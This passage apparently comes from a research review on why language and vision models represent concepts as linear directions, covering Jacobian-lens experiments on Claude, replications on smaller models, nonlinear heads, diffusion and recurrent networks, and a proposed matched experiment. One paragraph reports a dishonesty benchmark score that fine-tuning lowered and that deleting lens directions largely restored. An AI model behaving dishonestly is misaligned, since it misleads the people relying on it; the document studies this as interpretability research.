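In other experiments, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the hidden state's components along the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but accuracy on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read them back from the text.

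The model can also use a concept without relying on the lens direction for it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

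In another task, the model had to continue a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines at about the right point, although the lens decoded no numbers. Swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, the lens decoded numbers at many positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must also have represented line length while continuing the passage, because the length affected where it ended its lines. The lens decoded no numbers there because line length affected the output through a single token, the line break, and that effect depended on the length of the next word.

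### What lies outside the lens directions

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of hidden states that can be built from a few lens vectors. To measure how much of a hidden state lies in the J-space, they approximated the state as closely as they could by adding lens vectors with positive weights. Between about layers 38 and 92, vectors beyond the first 25 or so typically improved the fit no more than random directions would. Those 25 vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Most of what the middle layers contain therefore lies outside the J-space.

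*J-Space* (2026), a community article that includes a small reproduction, cautions that the 10% figure is not the J-space's share of the model's dimensions or information. The lens vectors outnumber the dimensions and may together span the whole space. A vector outside the J-space can still affect the logits, but its effect is spread over many words, as with a diffuse concept, or depends on the context. The remaining 90% is evidence that middle layers don't consist mainly of word directions, but not that 90% of the hidden state is unconnected to the output.

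The rest of the network responds unusually strongly to the lens directions. A feed-forward block amplified them by up to about ten times as much as random directions. It amplified the output directions of individual neurons in the previous layer by about as much as random ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components read from and write to the lens directions as to ordinary ones.

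Both explanations of linearity are consistent with this. Blocks might respond to these directions because training pushes every layer towards the output's coordinates, or they might have settled on shared directions that the output also uses. Nanda proposes a combination in which many components need to use the same direction for each concept, but any direction would work. If the output's direction has a slight advantage on most texts, while other influences vary from text to text and cancel, the components will tend to converge on a direction close to it. On this account, the concept has a fixed direction because components inside the network read it, and the output determines which direction that is.

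Gurnee and colleagues changed training instead of editing a trained model, which gives more direct evidence about cause. They took transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 carrying out tasks, interrupted them with a request to reflect, and fine-tuned the model only on the text of an ethical reflection. On new transcripts without that request, words like "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in the lens. A score for dishonesty on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and deleting the lens vectors of 176 related words brought it back to 0.22. So training a model to predict later words can change what its middle layers represent at earlier positions, along directions that the output defines. But the experiment does not show that the output made the model's features linear, because the model already had linear features before this fine-tuning.

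### Replications on smaller models

Replications outside Anthropic support the basic decoding results more strongly than the claims about which tasks need the J-space. *JLence*, one person's reproduction, covers four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of 42 in Gemma-2 9B, six layers earlier than the logit lens did. The article *J-Space* reports that in Gemma 3 4B, "spiders" was the Jacobian lens's top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34 for a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens decoded "spider" only after layer 26.

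*JLence* did not replicate the selective effects. Removing the 40 main directions of the lens vectors from Gemma-2 9B reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for random directions. Swapping Spanish for French also turned the continuation of the passage into French. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Gemma's most likely answer for Germany's capital from Berlin to Beijing, although it did not in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The ablation was cruder than Anthropic's and the models were far smaller, so the failure doesn't refute the result for Claude. But the evidence that some tasks use lens directions and others bypass them still comes mostly from one company's closed models.

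The lens may also offer little in small models. In *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers. The Jacobian was averaged over only 30 texts, but using 150 made almost no difference, and Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as 10 were enough for the lens to beat the others on Sonnet 4.5. *JLence* likewise found no advantage over the logit lens in the middle layers of its smallest model. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the average Jacobian has less to correct.

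*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests whether removing a single direction changes the answers of a Qwen model and of Ouro and Huginn, which run the same layers several times. After removal of the lens direction for the relevant concept, 61 to 72% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer. The lens direction is therefore specific to its concept, but the models usually answered correctly without it, so they must also hold the information in other directions.

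### A linear feature with no route to any output

Each of these linear features affects some output. Ownership of discs affects the predicted moves, belief states affect later symbols, refusal affects the reply, and the length of a line determines where it breaks. The part of a hidden state outside the J-space might contain a feature that affects no output, but the lens cannot reveal one because it averages over contexts and is limited to single words.

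A probe that succeeds where the lens decodes nothing is not enough to establish such a concept. Researchers would also need to vary the concept and compare the model's full probabilities at later positions, including after questions about it, since line length appeared in the lens only when the question required it. They would have to measure the size of the change in each context, because positive and negative effects can cancel in an average, as they do for b in the XOR network. The looped-transformer results suggest that concepts often have several copies, so researchers would have to change every copy at once. They would also need to check that the probe is not detecting some other feature that usually occurs with the concept.

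A feature that passed all these tests would pose a problem for both main explanations. If moving a hidden state along some direction never changes any output, the gradient along that direction is zero, so the loss cannot be keeping the feature there. The reader view would have the same problem, because a block that reads the feature without affecting the output receives no training signal to keep reading it. The feature might be left over from earlier in training, or it might come from the input embeddings, which can already represent a property of a word along a direction. Skip connections carry that representation forward even if no later layer uses it.

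## Do linear features appear without a softmax output?

If the softmax output makes features in the middle layers linear, replacing it should change how those layers represent features. Finding linear features in networks without a softmax output would show that the softmax is not necessary for them, though it could still be one of several causes in language models. If a network with a softmax output used a nonlinear code, the softmax would not be sufficient either.

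A language model's output layer combines a linear readout (the unembedding matrix) with a softmax loss. Experiments can change either one and keep the other.

### A nonlinear classification head

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using a small nonlinear network (an MLP) as the classification head in place of the unembedding matrix. In this task, a ÷ b is the number c for which b × c leaves the same remainder as a on division by 97. For example, 3 ÷ 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3. They also trained a linear probe on the hidden states that the head received, and blocked the probe's gradients so that it could not influence the model.

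The head reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, and the linear probe reached about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the probe decoded some information, but the head relied mostly on a code that the probe could not decode. In runs with other random seeds, the model arranged its input embeddings in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

A circle suits this task. The numbers other than 0 can be ordered so that dividing them means subtracting their positions, much as dividing powers means subtracting exponents. If the numbers lie around a circle in that order, the network can divide by rotating. The answers then also lie on a circle, and each has its highest dot product with its own point, as with the days of the week.

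A model with a linear unembedding matrix could not have reached 95% with the code from the failed runs, because the unembedding matrix is itself a linear probe. For the last layer, this follows almost by definition, as in the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem. The same training produced both kinds of code once the readout was nonlinear, which is more informative. Classification heads are normally trained with a softmax loss, so this result counts against the idea that gradient descent on such a loss always produces linear features.

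An MLP head also normally ends in a matrix multiplication, so the log-odds identity still holds for the head's own hidden layer. The transformer's last layer is then effectively a middle layer, one nonlinear step before the output. In some runs, linearity did not extend back across that step. But such heads usually lack a skip connection, so the part of the gradient that passes unchanged through a residual stream would stop at the head.

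The experiment covers only one task with 97 answers, and the probe read only last-layer states. Saurez and colleagues do not report how many seeds they ran, how often each code appeared, or any matching runs with a linear head. For the linear case they rely on earlier studies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) summarises such studies of modular addition, where networks regularly arrange both their embeddings and their last-layer weights in a circle. The last layer usually becomes organised before the embeddings settle. This order fits the inheritance view, although the last layer might simply learn faster.

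The training task also matters. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares the input embeddings of transformers trained on addition, using a probe that maps each number onto a circle according to its last digit. The probe was right 84% of the time for a model trained on nine-digit addition, but only 11%, close to chance, for one trained on three-digit addition.

### Vision models trained by regression

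Many vision models have no softmax output. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed 75% of the patches in each image, passed the rest through a transformer called the encoder, and had a smaller transformer, the decoder, predict the missing pixels. Training minimised the squared error between the predicted and original pixels. The decoder's last step is a matrix multiplication, so the predicted pixels are linear in its final state. Whether a picture shows a dog is not a weighted sum of pixel values, so the output gives no reason for the model to represent "dog" as a direction, even in the last layer.

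A linear probe on the encoder nonetheless sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories with 73.5% accuracy. In further experiments, He and colleagues kept the encoder's architecture the same but changed what the decoder had to predict. The probe reached 73.9% when the decoder predicted pixel values normalised within each patch. It reached 71.6% when the decoder predicted discrete tokens from a learned visual vocabulary, for which a softmax is the usual output, so the vocabulary did not make the categories easier to read linearly.

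The distance from the output mattered more. The probe scored 65.5% with one decoder block between the encoder and the pixels, and 73.5% with eight. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that the layers nearest the output specialise in reconstruction, so a deeper decoder leaves the encoder free to represent more abstract properties. On the inheritance view, we would not expect features to become more linear as the output gets further away.

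In *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024) trained a model closer to a language model, in that it predicts the patches of an image in order, each from the ones before. They trained one version by regression on pixels and another with a softmax-style loss on discrete tokens. Both worked, but regression gave stronger features. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by regression reached 84.0% on ImageNet with its weights frozen. This result is weaker evidence of linearity, because the classifier also learned which patches to attend to and so was not strictly linear.

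Video models show that the mid-network peak does not depend on a softmax output either. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or change shape. They probed V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict its own representations of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which reconstructs pixels. The two videos in a pair differed at only one point in time, so the probes could not rely on colour or texture. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, jumped to between 85 and 95% about a third of the way through, peaked in the middle third and then declined. The largest VideoMAE-v2 had a similar transition, but smaller versions did not show it reliably.

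The decline does not appear on every benchmark. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that on another, V-JEPA 2's accuracy rose from 52% a quarter of the way through the model to 86% at the final layer. An accurate probe also does not imply a simple steering vector. Joseph and colleagues found that the models represent an object's direction of motion in a circular arrangement, and that changing it required coordinated edits along dozens of dimensions.

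*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compared vision and language models with more than 144,000 linear probes. The vision models had several training objectives, some of which include a softmax, so these models are a poor test of the output's role. Still, the best fixed place to probe was in the last layer for vision models and 60% of the way through for language models, well before their final softmax over words.

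In language models, the best place was the normalised vector that the feed-forward block multiplies by its input matrix. This would be expected if linear readers inside the network shaped the features. But normalisation mainly rescales a vector, so the normalised vector's advantage over the ordinary hidden state may be weak evidence about directions.

These transformers all still have softmaxes in their attention blocks, and regression can also pass structure from the targets to the hidden layers, as it did in Yang and colleagues' network. The vision results therefore show that linear features don't need a softmax output, but not that the output has no influence.

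### Directions in image diffusion models

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current image, having been trained to minimise the squared error of that estimate. In many of these models the network is a U-Net, which compresses the image into a small set of numbers, called the bottleneck, and then expands it.

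In 2023, Kwon and colleagues found directions in the bottleneck that produce meaningful changes in the image. *FLUID* (2025), which uses such directions to disguise faces, describes the procedure. At every step, the researcher adds a vector Δh to the bottleneck state h and computes

next image = √α × P(noise estimate from h + Δh) + D(noise estimate from h) + fresh noise

Here P is the model's current guess at the finished image, α is a number set by the noise schedule, and D keeps the next image consistent with the current one. Only P uses the edited state.

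These edits are evidence for linear features in the intervention sense, but a vector that edits one image need not work on others. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that researchers developed the bottleneck methods mainly for edits to particular inputs. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) describes a method that finds directions independent of the image, using only the weights of the self-attention layers. In a model of faces, the directions corresponded to attributes such as age, gender and smiling. This result fits the reader view well, because the weights of internal readers were enough to find the directions, and it would be hard to derive a "smile" direction from an output layer that only estimates noise.

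### A nonlinear code under a softmax output

The reverse case comes from recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector, the state. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them in order (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). The output was a softmax over a linear function of the state, so the log-odds identity held exactly.

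The smallest networks used the same directions for a token wherever it appeared, and marked its position by magnitude. For example, suppose that token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and each position shrinks the vector by a factor of 0.4. The sequence A, B, B becomes

(1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.56)

A has the highest score, so the network outputs A, receives it as the next input, and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.56). B now has the highest score, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.4). The remaining (0, 0.16) gives B again. The factor must be below 0.5 so that the later tokens together cannot outweigh the current one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

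In this example, a linear probe can read the first token from the first entry of the state, which is at least 1 if the token is A and at most 0.56 if it is B. But the best linear probe for the third token is right for only five of the eight possible sequences. Over those sequences, the first entry takes the values 0, 0.16, 0.4, 0.56, 1, 1.16, 1.4 and 1.56, and the third token alternates between B and A along this list. The second entry is always 1.56 minus the first, so it gives the probe no more information.

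In GRUs with a 64-entry state, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position almost never worked. Edits that scaled a token's vector according to its position worked 87% of the time. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes that had to recover the whole sequence from the state.

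| Entries in the state | Network receives its previous outputs | Network does not |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The networks in both columns have the same softmax output and task. At 64 entries, both kinds of network solved the task, but the probe's accuracy differed between them by a factor of almost 90. The difference was in how later steps could use the state. A network that receives its own outputs as input can subtract the tokens it has already produced, so it can store the remaining ones in a form where each becomes readable only when its turn comes. A network without this feedback has to find each token in the full state, which favours a linear code.

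The result fits the log-odds theorems, because the next token to be repeated is always linear in the state. The later tokens are delayed concepts, and the output does not constrain how the network stores them. The size of the state also matters, because a separate direction for every combination of 30 tokens and nine positions would require 270 directions, and a state with 64 entries has room for at most 64 perpendicular ones.

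Csordás and colleagues point out that such a code only suits memories that the network reads in a fixed order, and they did not test whether transformers learn it. A transformer needs it less, because attention can read the hidden states of earlier tokens. Other gated networks may have a similar difficulty. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered the tokens of short sequences almost perfectly from simple recurrent networks, but less well at some positions from GRUs and from LSTMs, another gated type.

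### What a probe can find in an untrained network

A probe that finds a feature in a trained network often also works on a network with random weights, for reasons unrelated to training. Researchers should check for this before concluding that an output layer made the feature linear.

One reason is that a linear classifier in d dimensions can fit any yes-or-no labelling of almost any d + 1 points. A probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries can therefore fit 4,097 examples with arbitrary labels. Testing on new examples helps, but not if they contain the same words. An untrained transformer gives each token a random vector, and skip connections carry it through every layer. A probe for female nouns can learn the random vector for "queen" and recognise it in new sentences.

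Random nonlinear layers can also make a concept linear that was not linear before. Take two binary facts, a and b, stored in separate entries. Their XOR is not linear in those entries. Now add a neuron with arbitrary weights, such as f = ReLU(0.7a + 0.4b − 0.5). Its value is 0.2 when only a is 1, 0.6 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Then

a XOR b = 2a + b − 5f

in all four cases. Nearly any neuron would do, provided that its ReLU is on for some of the four cases and off for others. A probe that improves with depth is therefore not in itself evidence that training made the concept linear.

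This objection applies more to some of the results above than to others. The probes for impossible videos were at chance in V-JEPA 2's early layers, and some smaller trained models never reached good accuracy, so random layers probably would not either. But probes could read a moving object's speed from the earliest layers, and they might do nearly as well on an untrained network. The 11% score in *Convergent Evolution* shows that the circular probe cannot find a last digit in just any set of number embeddings.

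### The experiment that is missing

The cleanest test would be to train several language models that differ only in the output head or the loss, then compare how their middle layers represent the same concepts. No one appears to have published such a test. Oskin's training interventions changed the directions in the middle layers but kept the output layer.

The nearest attempt to test this, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), compares transformers that write the answer to an arithmetic problem either as one token or digit by digit, units first. In linear probes of the residual stream at the equals sign, models that wrote one token represented all three digits of the answer at layer 3. Models that wrote separate digits represented only the units digit there, and probes for the other digits stayed near chance in every layer. Nonlinear probes also failed on the missing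 digits, which means the models had not yet computed them. The experiment therefore shows that the output can affect what information the earlier layers contain, but leaves open whether it affects the form in which they represent it.

A matched experiment on language models would need at least these versions, with the same layers, training text and starting weights:

| Output | Linear readout of the final hidden state | Softmax loss |
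|---|---|---|
| Standard unembedding matrix | Yes | Yes |
| MLP head | No | Yes |
| Regression on a fixed vector for each token | Yes | No |

In the regression version, each token y has a fixed target vector e(y), and the model minimises the squared distance between its output and the vector of the token that actually comes next. The best possible output is the average of the targets, weighted by their probabilities:

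P(1) e(1) + P(2) e(2) + …

If the target vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the dot product of this output with e(y) is P(y). Real vocabularies are too large for exactly perpendicular vectors, but random vectors are nearly perpendicular. They are also a better choice than word vectors from an existing model, because the differences between those may already be parallel.

The regression model would make probabilities linear at the output, while the standard model makes log-odds linear. As with the belief states, the two are hard to tell apart near a probability of 0.5, but a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to the log-odds and only 0.09 to the probability. If readings in the middle layers followed the log-odds in the standard model and the probabilities in the regression model, that would be strong evidence that the output shapes them.

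If earlier layers inherit linearity from the output, probes and steering vectors should work less well in the middle layers of the MLP-head model, especially for concepts that affect the next word. If internal readers are responsible, the middle layers of all three models should be about equally linear, and differences should appear only near the end. The comparison would need several seeds for each version, because the modular-division model learned different codes with different seeds. It would also need an untrained copy as a baseline, and it would have to compare the models at points where they predict text equally well. Otherwise, a worse output layer could weaken the features just by making the whole model worse.
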